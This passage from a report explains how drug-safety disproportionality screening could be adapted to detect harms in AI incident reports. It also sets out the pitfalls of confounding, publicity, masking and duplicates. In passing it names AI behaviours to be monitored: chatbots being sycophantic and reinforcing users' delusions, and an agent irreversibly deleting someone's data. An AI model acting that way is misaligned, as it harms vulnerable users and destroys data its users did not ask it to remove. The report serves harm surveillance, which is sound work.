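The Uppsala Monitoring Centre applies the IC rule, according to *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase*. The European Medicines Agency uses the ROR with extra conditions. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) describes these conditions. The agency calculates the ratio separately for Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world. At least one region must have a lower bound above 1 and at least five cases, or three if the drug is under additional monitoring. The event must also be on a list of medically important events.

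Model A passes every threshold in the table but could fail the European rule. If its 20 reports were split evenly among the five regions, each region would have four, one short of the minimum.

### How well the screens find known side effects

To test a screen, researchers need pairs of drug and harm for which they already know whether the drug causes the harm. The European agency takes them from the official product information, which lists each drug's recognised side effects. Sensitivity is the share of those side effects that the screen flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are on the list. A flag for a real side effect that nobody has recognised yet counts as a false alarm, so the measured precision is a little too low.

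In *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance*, Candore (2016) found that the ROR rule had a sensitivity of 40.6% and a precision of 11.0% when it required at least three reports. Raising the minimum to five lowered sensitivity to 35.6% and raised precision to 15.3%. Even then, the rule produced five or six false alarms for each known side effect it flagged.

Candore and colleagues later ran a larger test, with 37,154 listed side effects. With a minimum of five reports, the screen flagged only 11.2% of them, at a precision of 13.6%. It could not have found many of the side effects it missed, because 81% of those listed had never appeared in a spontaneous report to the database. Of the 7,256 that had at least one report, the screen found 4,143, or 57%.

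The results of the two tests, 35.6% and 11.2%, should not be read as a decline. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that such figures depend on the reference list and on when the test takes place. They are most useful for comparing methods on the same database at the same time.

Many listed side effects were already known from trials before the drug went on sale, so the more relevant test for surveillance uses only those discovered or confirmed afterwards. On that test, the same screen had a sensitivity of 25.7% and a precision of 4.2%, or about one such side effect in every 24 flags.

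Collecting more reports does not necessarily improve screening. When Candore and colleagues added reports of non-serious reactions to the database, the number of flags rose by 5.5%. When they replaced the added reports with fake ones that paired the same drugs and reactions at random, the number of flags was still 4.4% higher than in the original database. An AI company that makes its complaint button more prominent should therefore expect more flags even if the new reports contain nothing useful.

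The choice of statistic matters surprisingly little. PROTECT, a European research project, tested 15 screening rules based on five statistics against known side effects of 220 products. It used seven databases, four of which belonged to companies. No rule was best at both sensitivity and precision. Candore's summary of the averaged results shows that changing the threshold altered performance more than changing the statistic, and that the ROR with a suitable threshold could roughly reproduce any of the other rules. A screen for AI could reasonably start with the ROR, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet, leaving more time for choosing the threshold.

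Raising the minimum number of reports is a better way to reduce false alarms than requiring a higher reporting ratio. It removes many false alarms and misses few real side effects. Requiring a higher ratio misses more of them, because drugs that increase a risk only modestly also tend to have modest reporting ratios.

Precision also falls the longer a drug has been on the market. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this to the growing volume and variety of reports, wider use of the drug and changes in what people report. AI models rarely stay on the market for decades, so having too few reports about each version may be a bigger problem for them than age.

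Some harms are much easier to detect than others. Screening methods are usually judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method ranks a true pair of product and harm above a false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Towards early detection of adverse drug reactions*, the gamma-Poisson shrinker had an AUC of 0.955 for febrile neutropenia, a fever with a shortage of white blood cells, but 0.779 for severe allergic reactions.

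The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, an American research programme, built a reference set around four conditions, including heart attack and gastrointestinal bleeding. In tests on FDA reports using this set, some conditions were easier to detect than others, and methods that adjusted for distortions such as the patient's other drugs beat the plain ratios. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* used the set to test the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and a newer method on journal articles instead of reports. Scores ranged from 0.817 to 0.972 for bleeding and from 0.626 to 0.765 for heart attack. Heart attacks have so many ordinary causes that few people suspect a drug. For the same reason, a screen for AI would probably do better with a strange harm, such as a user's belief that the chatbot is a dead relative, than with depression.

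### What the method needs, and whether AI reports provide it

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports or of reports about AI medical devices. Researchers have counted and classified the device reports. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that 108 of 429 reports were possibly connected with the AI, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell. A screen could still process those 148, since it needs only a product and an event, but people following up its flags would often lack the information to investigate them.

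The European Medicines Agency's guideline assumes that the reports about other products cover a diverse range of products, most of them unconnected with the event. EudraVigilance held reports on about half a million drugs in 2016. But far fewer companies make general-purpose chatbots, and most of the reports may be about one company's chatbots.

This would disable some of the measures. The ratio of observed to expected reports cannot exceed N/(a + b), the total number of reports divided by the number about the product. If half of all reports concern one chatbot, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every delusion in the database involves that chatbot. After shrinkage, EB05 would always stay below its threshold of 2. The PRR and ROR have no such limit because they leave the product out of the comparison group, but that group may then consist of a few small rivals with unusual users.

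A statistical screen needs reports of many kinds of event, because ordinary complaints provide the background for comparison. If a database accepts only reports of deaths, then deaths make up 100% of the reports about every product, and the PRR for death is always 1. Bommasani and colleagues instead advise starting with a narrow set of harms, which makes sense when staff read every report but leaves a statistical screen with little to compare. A company could do both by storing all complaints, including those about billing and slow answers, and having staff read only the serious ones.

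**Common coding.** Without an AI equivalent of MedDRA, inconsistent codes can scatter similar cases and also create false signals. Suppose model A's provider files a user's false belief under "reinforced delusion", while its competitors file the same thing under "emotional distress". Model A will then have a high PRR for "reinforced delusion" because its provider labels reports more precisely. One team should code the reports for all products, without knowing which product each report concerns. Product names should also be coded consistently.

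**Independent reports.** The confidence interval treats model A's 20 reports as 20 separate pieces of evidence. If they described only five people, four times each, removing the duplicates would lower the PRR from 4.0 to 1.0. The problem is harder if the reports describe 20 different people who all used one badly configured app. These are real cases and belong in the count, but they are strong evidence against that app and much weaker evidence against the model. Publicity can also produce a burst of connected reports.

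With 50 AI products and 200 codes for harm, a screen that meets all these conditions still tests 10,000 pairs. If no product had any link with any harm and every pair had plenty of reports, about 250 pairs would by chance alone have an ROR interval whose lower end is above 1. Tan and colleagues describe newer methods that limit the proportion of false discoveries across the whole table, and several are available as free software.

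### A harm that all models share

Suppose every model in the invented example reinforced delusions as often as model A does. Model A would still have 20 such reports out of 500, but the other models would have 380 instead of 95 out of 9,500. The database would contain 400 reports of delusions instead of 115. But the PRR would be 4%/4%, or 1.0, and the IC would be zero, so the screen would no longer detect the harm even though it had become far more common.

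Drug databases are less vulnerable to this problem because they cover many different kinds of drugs. If every antidepressant causes the same side effect, reports about antibiotics and blood-pressure pills still provide a contrast. Chatbots are much more alike because their developers train them on similar text and often train them to give answers people approve of, which could easily make all of them too agreeable. The method is therefore weakest at detecting harms caused by the way the whole industry builds its products, and those harms could affect the most people.

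Adding other kinds of product to the database would restore some contrast. Suppose it also held 90,000 reports about search engines, games and other software, and 90 of these described delusions. The share would be 4% for chatbots and 0.1% for everything else, a PRR of 40. Part of that ratio would reflect which problems people think to report, since someone who becomes deluded while using a map app is unlikely to report it to the app's maker. Even so, an analyst could have learned from the ratio in 2023 that a possible link between delusions and chatbots in general was worth investigating.

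### Comparisons within AI

The worked example compares providers, the obvious comparison for a regulator or a public database, but providers' customers differ. A model that many people use for companionship will attract more reports about mental health than one used mainly to write software, even if the two behave the same way.

Comparing versions of one product removes much of that difference. Suppose 200 of model A's 500 reports concern its latest version, and these include 16 of the 20 reports of delusions. The latest version's PRR compared with earlier versions is (16/200)/(4/300), or 6.0, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 18. That would be a good reason to examine the update. A provider can make this comparison using only its own complaints.

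The comparison works best for harms that appear quickly. A delusion that builds over two months may begin under one version and lead to a report under the next, which is then wrongly blamed. Researchers have tested drug screens at monthly intervals, but OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update of April 2025 so soon that a monthly screen could easily have run too late. Versions that last only a few days need a daily count, and most of them will never collect enough reports for a stable ratio.

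Analysts can also compare reports across deployers. If a model reinforces delusions in one companion app but not in the other apps built on it, the more likely source is that app's system prompt or user base. If the problem occurs in every app that uses the model but in few that use other models, the model is the more likely source. Analysts need to know which model each app was running at the time of each reported incident, which deployers may not want to disclose.

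Comparing groups of users can reveal a harm that is diluted in the overall figures. The European agency divides the ROR among children by the ROR among everyone else to find reactions that are more disproportionate in children. An AI provider could do the same for teenagers, or for people who talk to the product for several hours a day. In tests on large drug databases, calculating the ROR separately for each group improved sensitivity and precision, and age and region were among the most promising ways to divide the reports. The agency cautions in its guideline that small databases may not benefit, and any AI database would be small at first.

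None of these comparisons can detect a harm that is equally common across providers, versions, deployers and users. The simplest safeguard is a list of events so serious and so often caused by drugs that staff review them whatever the statistics show. Drug regulators already use such a list alongside the ratios. In Candore's figures, 14.2% of pairs that were on this list but had failed the five-report ROR rule matched a known side effect, compared with 15.3% of the pairs the rule flagged, so reviewing the listed events was almost as productive as following the statistics. The figure was only 2.4% for pairs that had failed the same rule but involved an important event with a fatal outcome.

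A list for AI might include a first psychotic episode, a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and an agent's irreversible deletion of someone's data. The people writing the list have to think of each outcome beforehand, but they don't have to guess how the AI will cause it.

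## How report screening misleads

In the invented database, delusions made up 4% of the reports about model A and 1% of the reports about other models, which gave model A a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4.0. The model's behaviour could explain the difference, but so could its users, its press coverage or the complaints people make about its competitors. The PRR can change greatly even if model A harms the same people.

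| Invented example | Model A: delusions / all reports | Other models: delusions / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original database | 20 / 500 | 95 / 9,500 | 4.0 |
| Only users with an earlier mental illness | 18 / 180 | 38 / 380 | 1.0 |
| Publicity adds 40 delusion reports about model A | 60 / 540 | 95 / 9,500 | 11.1 |
| Publicity adds 300 delusion reports about model B | 20 / 500 | 395 / 9,800 | 0.99 |
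| Customers send 9,500 billing complaints about other models | 20 / 500 | 95 / 19,000 | 8.0 |

### Who uses the product

*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs of drug and harm in VigiBase that a simple screen gets wrong. One pair is insulin and ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. VigiBase has 167 reports of this pair, compared with 114 expected from the rest of the database. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, there are 81 reports of stroke with insulin, compared with 166 expected. Epidemiologists call this error confounding by indication.

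Troubled people may seek out a particular chatbot in the same way. Suppose 180 of model A's 500 reports mention an earlier mental illness, because many lonely or distressed people use it for company. Only 380 of the 9,500 reports about other models mention one. For every model, 10% of the reports that mention an earlier mental illness describe delusions, compared with 0.6% of the remaining reports. Model A's PRR is therefore 1.0 in both groups, and the difference in users explains all of the original PRR of 4.0. All the models might still be harming people with a mental illness equally, which this comparison would not show.

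The usual correction is to group reports by patients' other conditions, but this depends on what reporters write down. Among insulin reports that do not mention diabetes, there are still somewhat more strokes than predicted, probably because many of those patients have diabetes too. Likewise, a chatbot user may not mention an earlier psychosis, and a relative who fills in the form may not know about it.

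The correction can also hide a real harm. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, has 70 reports of anaemia against a predicted 23. The excess disappears when only leukaemia patients are counted, with 33 reports against a predicted 36, but a third of the comparison reports involve three other leukaemia drugs that are also associated with anaemia. An analyst who compares one companion app only with other companion apps could likewise miss a harm they share.

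Keeping only serious reports can also hide a signal. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it, against a predicted 152. Among serious reports alone, the signal disappears, with 261 reports against a predicted 291. Pembrolizumab patients are frail, so most of their reports count as serious regardless of the reaction reported. The filter therefore removes mainly mild reports about other drugs. Heart failure then makes up a larger share of the remaining comparison reports, which raises the predicted count.

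Sometimes a form or a coder records the reason for using a product as a harm. Lanadelumab has 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, compared with an expected count of 0.6 calculated from the database, because doctors prescribe it for that disorder. "Loneliness" could easily become the leading reported harm of companion apps in the same way.

Screening can also flag one product when another product used with it is the real cause of the harm. The blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide seems to cause coughing until the analyst excludes patients who also take ACE inhibitors, which do cause it. For an AI agent, the other product may be connected software that deletes files when it receives an ordinary command.

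### Publicity

Suppose newspapers report on delusions among model A's users, and 40 more people then send in accounts. Some describe old episodes, and others would never have connected the episode with a chatbot without reading the story. The PRR rises to 11.1 even though the model is doing no more harm than before.

VigiBase had one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine up to 1998. That year a paper, since retracted as fraudulent, claimed a link, and in 1999 there were 42 reports when only 0.4 were expected based on the database. Reports of autism with other vaccines also increased, though none of these vaccines causes autism.

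Publicity can also prompt reports of a real harm. Pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, damages heart valves. The French national database held no reports of this before a safety alert and 63 after it, with a reporting odds ratio of 9,400. Five of the 63 cases dated from before the alert, so the increase reflects when doctors started looking for damage that was already occurring.

Not every warning has this effect. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared reports before and after FDA alerts on 43 drugs, and did the same for a sham date five quarters before each alert. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates, and rose by 50% or more after seven of each. In *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, the reporting odds ratio rose for 14 drugs after an alert or label change and fell for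 17.

The sham comparison may understate the effect, because the earlier date often falls while use of a new drug and reports about it are still growing. Four of the five authors also worked for a company that had built a platform for mining these reports. Still, the results are a good reason not to dismiss a signal just because a warning came first. The effect of an alert read mainly by doctors is also a poor guide to the effect of a long newspaper investigation, and there have been several of those into chatbot-linked delusions.

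Analysts usually account for publicity by plotting the ratio over time beside the dates of warnings and press coverage. For AI, they also need the date each harm began. If most of the 40 new reports about model A describe delusions that began before the coverage, publicity probably explains the increase. If most of the delusions began in the week after an update, the update is worth investigating, even if many articles appeared that month.

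### Time since launch

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that the number of British reports about seven anti-inflammatory painkillers rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then fell. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which may explain much of the pattern. Textbooks later presented the "Weber effect" as a general rule.

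More recent data mostly contradict the Weber effect. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration*, examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs. On average, reports increased for three quarters after approval and then stayed level. This study also came largely from the data-mining company. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, found five different patterns among 15 cancer drugs, none of which quite matched Weber's. For seven of the drugs, they could also divide the reports by estimated sales, but this did not produce his pattern either. The effect does appear occasionally. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for one of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy.

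Weber noted that the fall in reports came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones held steady. Later authors often left this out. When this happens, serious harms make up a growing share of a product's reports as it ages, and its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for them rises for no medical reason.

AI products could show the same pattern within weeks. A new version often brings a burst of complaints about its tone or a missing feature, which would make serious reports a smaller share of the total just when the provider most needs to notice them. A fair comparison would therefore use the same period after each release, such as the first 14 days, rather than include all of an old version's reports.

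### Masking

Now suppose the newspapers write about model B instead, and people send in 300 reports about it, all of delusions. Delusions then make up 395 of the 9,800 reports about models other than A, or 4.03%. Model A's share is still 4%, but its PRR drops from 4.0 to 0.99, so the signal disappears even though model A's users are no safer.

Reports about statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, hid a safety signal for the antidepressant venlafaxine. Both have a reporting link with rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and statins account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. In 2003 there were 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis for venlafaxine against an expected 23, so screening did not flag the drug until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports of rhabdomyolysis, the 2003 figures became 14 reports against an expected 6, which means the statin reports had delayed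 the signal by about seven years.

The standard remedy is to remove the dominant product. Analysts working with an AI database of a few dozen products could repeat the whole screen, leaving out each product in turn. This should be routine, because one or two companies may receive most of the reports. Analysts should publish every version of the result, because someone who keeps removing products in search of a favoured signal will usually find one.

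A surge in unrelated reports about other models has the opposite effect. If a payment failure produces 9,500 billing complaints about those models, delusions fall to 0.5% of their reports and model A's PRR doubles to 8.0.

### Duplicates, connected reports and codes

*Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21,645,384 records from the FDA's drug database and removed 3,363,487 of them, about 16%, as duplicates. It kept one record per case number, which removes successive updates to a case, but a patient whose doctor and pharmacist each opened a case would still count twice.

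Reports about different people can also have a common origin. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia (the inability to feel pleasure) with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, compared with 101 predicted from the database. But 95% of these reports list the same seven complaints, including hair loss, discomfort and emotional distress, a combination that otherwise appears only six times in VigiBase. A lawsuit probably produced them. Excluding reports that list all seven complaints, there are 67 reports of anhedonia with docetaxel, fewer than the 97 predicted.

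A law firm or campaign could organize many complaints about an AI product. A chatbot can reword one complaint a thousand times, so a search for identical text would miss the copies. Dates, submitting accounts and unusual combinations of complaints are better clues that reports are connected. Connected reports may still describe real injuries, so staff should label them instead of deleting them, and run the screen with and without them.

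The choice of codes can hide a signal or create one. Tisagenlecleucel has three reports under the term "respiratory tract infection", against a predicted two, but a wider search that includes pneumonia and sinusitis finds 109 against a predicted 83. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, the wide category is misleading. The drug has 23 reports of nerve damage of any kind against a predicted 16, which could be chance, but 3 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a specific nerve disorder, against a predicted 0.1. No level of detail is right for every harm, so an AI screen should test both narrow codes such as "believes the chatbot is a dead relative" and broad ones such as "delusion".

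Screening tools can also lose reports when they don't recognise the product's name. OpenVigil, a free tool for analysing drug reports, discards about 30% of raw FDA data for this reason, according to its *Cave-at document*, a list of warnings published with the tool. An AI screen could similarly lose reports that name an app but not its model.

### Multiple testing

In a screen of 10,000 pairs of AI product and harm that uses 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about 250 false flags. Users can be divided by four age groups and two sexes to correct for confounding, but this raises the number of tests to 80,000 and the false flags to about 2,000. Using 99% intervals instead would reduce the 2,000 to about 400.

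The likelihood ratio test that Tan and colleagues describe controls the problem more directly. For each product, a computer measures how strongly each harm stands out. It then distributes the product's reports at random among the harms, in proportion to how common each harm is in the database, and records the largest value that results. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the top value tends to be by chance alone. The test flags only harms whose actual value exceeds, say, 95% of these simulated top values.

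These methods deal with chance alone. A thousand reports from one lawsuit would pass any of them easily.

### Rofecoxib

The best-known failure to catch a harm early involves rofecoxib, a painkiller that causes heart attacks. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck sold it as Vioxx. It was meant to relieve arthritis without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers cause.

Suppose 100,000 older people take an ordinary painkiller for a year and 1,000 of them have heart attacks. Another 100,000 take a drug that doubles the risk, and 2,000 have heart attacks. The extra 1,000 heart attacks look the same as the others. If doctors report one heart attack in 500, the ordinary painkiller gets two reports and the dangerous drug gets four. With 200 reports of other kinds for each drug, the PRR is about 2, but four reports are too few to rule out chance and fall below the European minimum of five.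 More users would produce more reports, but a sceptic could still attribute them to age, because people with arthritis are old and have many heart attacks anyway.

Trials and insurance records instead established that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. Merck's VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either a high dose of rofecoxib or the older painkiller naproxen. The rofecoxib group had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 heart attacks compared with four in the naproxen group. (The article reported 17 of the 20 because the other three came after a cut-off date.) The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA added a warning to rofecoxib's label in April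 2002.

Studies of insurance and health-plan records came next. In 2002 Wayne Ray and colleagues found that serious heart disease was more common among Tennessee Medicaid patients taking high doses of rofecoxib, but not among those taking ordinary doses. Daniel Solomon and colleagues reported in 2004 that older Americans on rofecoxib had 24% higher odds of a heart attack than those on celecoxib, a similar drug. In August 2004 David Graham of the FDA reported that, in a study of 1.4 million members of a California health plan, the odds of serious coronary heart disease were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib.

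The argument ended with APPROVe, Merck's placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps in 2,586 people. In the trial, 46 people on the drug and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other events involving blood clots. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the earlier trials and concluded that the risk had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck disputed their method.

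The number of people harmed is also in dispute. Graham first estimated that taking celecoxib instead of rofecoxib would have prevented about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He and his colleagues later put the excess at 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious coronary heart disease, mainly because they replaced the risks from the Californian study with the higher ones from Merck's two trials. Merck and senior FDA officials objected. Both estimates multiply a risk by national use. Nobody could have counted the cases individually, because nothing distinguishes a heart attack caused by rofecoxib from any other.

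### AI harms that resemble ordinary troubles

Depression, divorce and bad investments are hard to trace to AI through reports, as heart attacks are hard to trace to a drug, because they are common anyway. Suppose that 50,000 of a chatbot's million users would become depressed in a given year without it, and that using it raises the number to 55,000. The chatbot has caused 5,000 cases, but that is only one in 11, and all 55,000 users can probably think of some other reason for their depression. Few will file a report. Those who do will be hard to tell from people who were already depressed, and a newspaper article about chatbots and depression could multiply the number of reports in a week.

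A handful of detailed reports can make up for weak statistics if the harm is distinctive. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal reaction to sunlight, in VigiBase, fewer than the expected 37. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre still identified a signal in 2009, from 16 cases in eight countries. In four cases the reaction cleared up when the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those four it returned when the patient started again. A transcript of a user who believes that a chatbot is a dead relative can be similarly specific evidence. Sixteen reports of depressed users would not be as specific, because depression lifts and returns for many reasons.

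A company that has screened its complaints and found no excess of depression has therefore learned almost nothing about whether its product causes depression. To find out, it needs to compare users with similar people who use the product less or not at all.

### Weak studies of public report data

Anyone can download the FDA's drug reports and calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR). About 100 studies mined the database for safety signals in 2021 and 600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), and the 2025 count had passed 600 by September. The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of these studies in 2024, nearly 60% of all its papers, and stopped accepting unsolicited ones in July 2025. The publisher Frontiers began to require independent validation of such studies, and one of its journals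 has rejected 739 submissions based on the database since July 2024.

Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist in Grenoble, told Retraction Watch that many of these papers have no research question. They often include several disproportionality measures calculated from the same reports, which looks thorough but adds almost no evidence. In one paper, researchers linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), apparently unaware that doctors prescribe the drug for it. Khouri worries that such findings lead patients to stop taking drugs they need. In *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025), he and his colleagues connect the large number of these papers with the convenient public dashboards that regulators now offer.

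Drug reports are only one of the sources involved. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) identified nine health datasets with signs of exploitation by paper mills, businesses that produce scientific papers for sale. The number of papers using these datasets reached 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than expected from earlier trends. Spick and colleagues suspect that AI-assisted writing is part of the cause.

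Specialists recognized the problem before it was at its worst. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that over 75% of published studies left out details that readers need to understand or repeat the analysis, and that more than two-thirds of authors overstated or misread their results. In response, 34 experts drew up a guideline, READUS-PV, through two rounds of voting and a final meeting. Its checklist has 14 items with 32 recommendations, with a shorter list for abstracts.

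Under the READUS-PV reporting guideline, authors should explain why they did the study and why reports can answer its question. They should name the database, the extraction date, every exclusion and the thresholds, and present all results with confidence intervals. They should also describe any review of individual cases, and state that disproportionality alone cannot prove causation or measure how often a harm occurs. The guideline covers only how authors describe a study, so a pointless study can satisfy it. The already large number of disproportionality studies grew after the guideline was published in May 2024.

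### What an AI incident database should publish

A public database of AI incidents will attract the same kind of study, along with rival companies, lawyers and campaigners looking for a large number to cite. Its managers can't prevent misuse, but they can supply the information that analysts need to interpret the reports properly and that critics can use to expose careless analysis.

| What to publish | Error it helps to expose |
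|---|---|
| One entry per case, with links to duplicates and to other cases of the same fault | Counting one event many times |
| Separate dates for the start of the harm and the arrival of the report | Mistaking publicity for a new harm |
| Reason for use and earlier illnesses, in fields separate from the harm | Confounding by indication |
| Type of reporter, and any known lawsuit or campaign | Treating connected reports as independent |
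| App, model and exact version, including "unknown" | Blaming the wrong product |
| Counts for all complaints, including trivial ones | Masking and dilution |
| A log of warnings, major press coverage and changes to the form or codes | Reading a change in reporting as a change in risk |
| Dated copies of the whole database | Results that nobody can reproduce |

The front page should not rank products by number of reports, because report counts mostly reflect popularity. If the managers publish ratios, they should show the number of reports behind each one and the ratio recalculated without the dominant product. They should also list the signals that staff have investigated and rejected, with reasons, so that anyone who finds the same ratio later can see what explained it.

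Deciding how much data to make public is harder. Full transcripts would expose the people in them, and Spick and colleagues argue that permissive access makes exploitation easy. But outsiders with access to drug reports have found real problems. Khouri himself points to a disproportionality analysis that linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer. Further studies supported the link, and it led to a change in the drug's label. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone download the coded cases, with identifying details removed, and to release transcripts only to researchers who register a question and a method beforehand. An independent body should decide on those requests, because a provider would have a motive to refuse its critics.

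## Measuring rates with usage data and active surveillance

To measure how often a product harms people, analysts need to know how many people used it and how often the same harm occurs without it. Reports of harm don't include either figure. In April 2021, American health officials had to estimate both figures within days, after six women developed rare blood clots following the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine.

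### Observed and expected cases

All six women had clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Doctors rarely see the two together. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that they were reviewing the cases and recommended a pause in vaccination (Marks and Schuchat, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*).

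A day later Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, compared the six cases with the number to expect without the vaccine:

1. *Exposure.* Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 doses.
2. *Time at risk.* The calculation covered 41 days of vaccination. On average a woman had been at risk for about half of that time, or 5.6% of a year.
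3. *Background rate.* Published estimates for this kind of clot ranged from about 0.5 to 2 cases per 100,000 people a year.
4. *Expected cases.* The lowest background rate gives 1,402,712 × 0.5/100,000 × 0.056, or 0.39 cases. The highest gives 1.58.
5. *Ratio.* Six cases are 15.2 times the lowest expected number and 3.8 times the highest.

Even if 1.58 cases were expected, chance alone would produce six or more only about 0.6% of the time.

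Shimabukuro called this a "relatively crude analysis", according to Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021). The youngest patient was 18, so she was outside the age group. Johnson & Johnson also presented a higher background rate, 2.64 per 100,000 for women aged 18 to 34, which would lower the ratio to 2.9. Other errors made the vaccine look safer than it was. The background rate included clots in people with normal platelets, and doctors had probably not reported every case. Nobody had reported clots with low platelets after 182 million doses of the two other vaccines in use.

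*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses by 21 April. The rate was 7.0 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women. The CDC's advisers compared these rates with the vaccine's benefits. A million doses given to the younger women would cause about seven cases and prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. In the older women, a million doses would cause about one case and prevent 394 deaths. On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination of all adults, and the FDA added a warning. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

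### Incident counts and miles driven

The vaccine calculation depended on a count of doses. Few AI providers publish comparable usage counts, but California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check the AI Incident Database, whose entries come mostly from the news.

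Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database had at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which chance could explain.

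Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to classify every month by its level and trend of risk. The sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.062. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although the dates span only 74.)

The mismatch is partly due to the sources covering different events. The database includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas that a driver was supervising, and journalists ignore most minor collisions. Still, the news-based counts would have been almost useless for tracking collisions in California.

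From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed level, but the number per million miles appeared to fall because the cars were driving more miles. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

The choice of denominator can determine whether a chatbot's rate of harm appears to rise or fall. Suppose that in one year the number of users doubles, the number of conversations quadruples and the number of reported harms triples. Reported harms per user rise by half, while reported harms per conversation fall by a quarter. Conversations are the better denominator for a harm that a single answer can cause, such as a wrong dose. Users grouped by hours of use are better for a delusion that builds up over weeks.

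Since most AI products have no reliable denominator, Abraham and colleagues propose that experts assign each type of harm to one of six phases, much as health agencies did during the pandemic:

1. *No evidenced occurrence.* Nobody has recorded an incident.
2. *Rare occurrence.* Incidents are sporadic.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated.* Incidents increase faster than use.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated.* The rate is high and steady.
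5. *Endemic and mitigated.* Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less damage.
6. *Rare and mitigated.* Controls work, and incidents are few and mild.

Regulators could just keep watch during the first two phases and send investigators during the third and fourth, but it is hard to tell which phase applies. When Abraham and colleagues applied fixed statistical rules to self-driving cars, two of the phases never occurred. For deepfakes (faked images, video or sound), the rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of nothing that had reduced the risk in a lasting way. They measured exposure to deepfakes by counting the stars users had given eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a poor guide to how many fakes people make.

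Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know the technology have to make the judgement. To show that this can work, they identified three turning points from the database's entries on self-driving cars, including the company Cruise's arrival in and departure from California. But they had already analysed California's records for the same paper, so the test was not blind.

### Health records of a whole population

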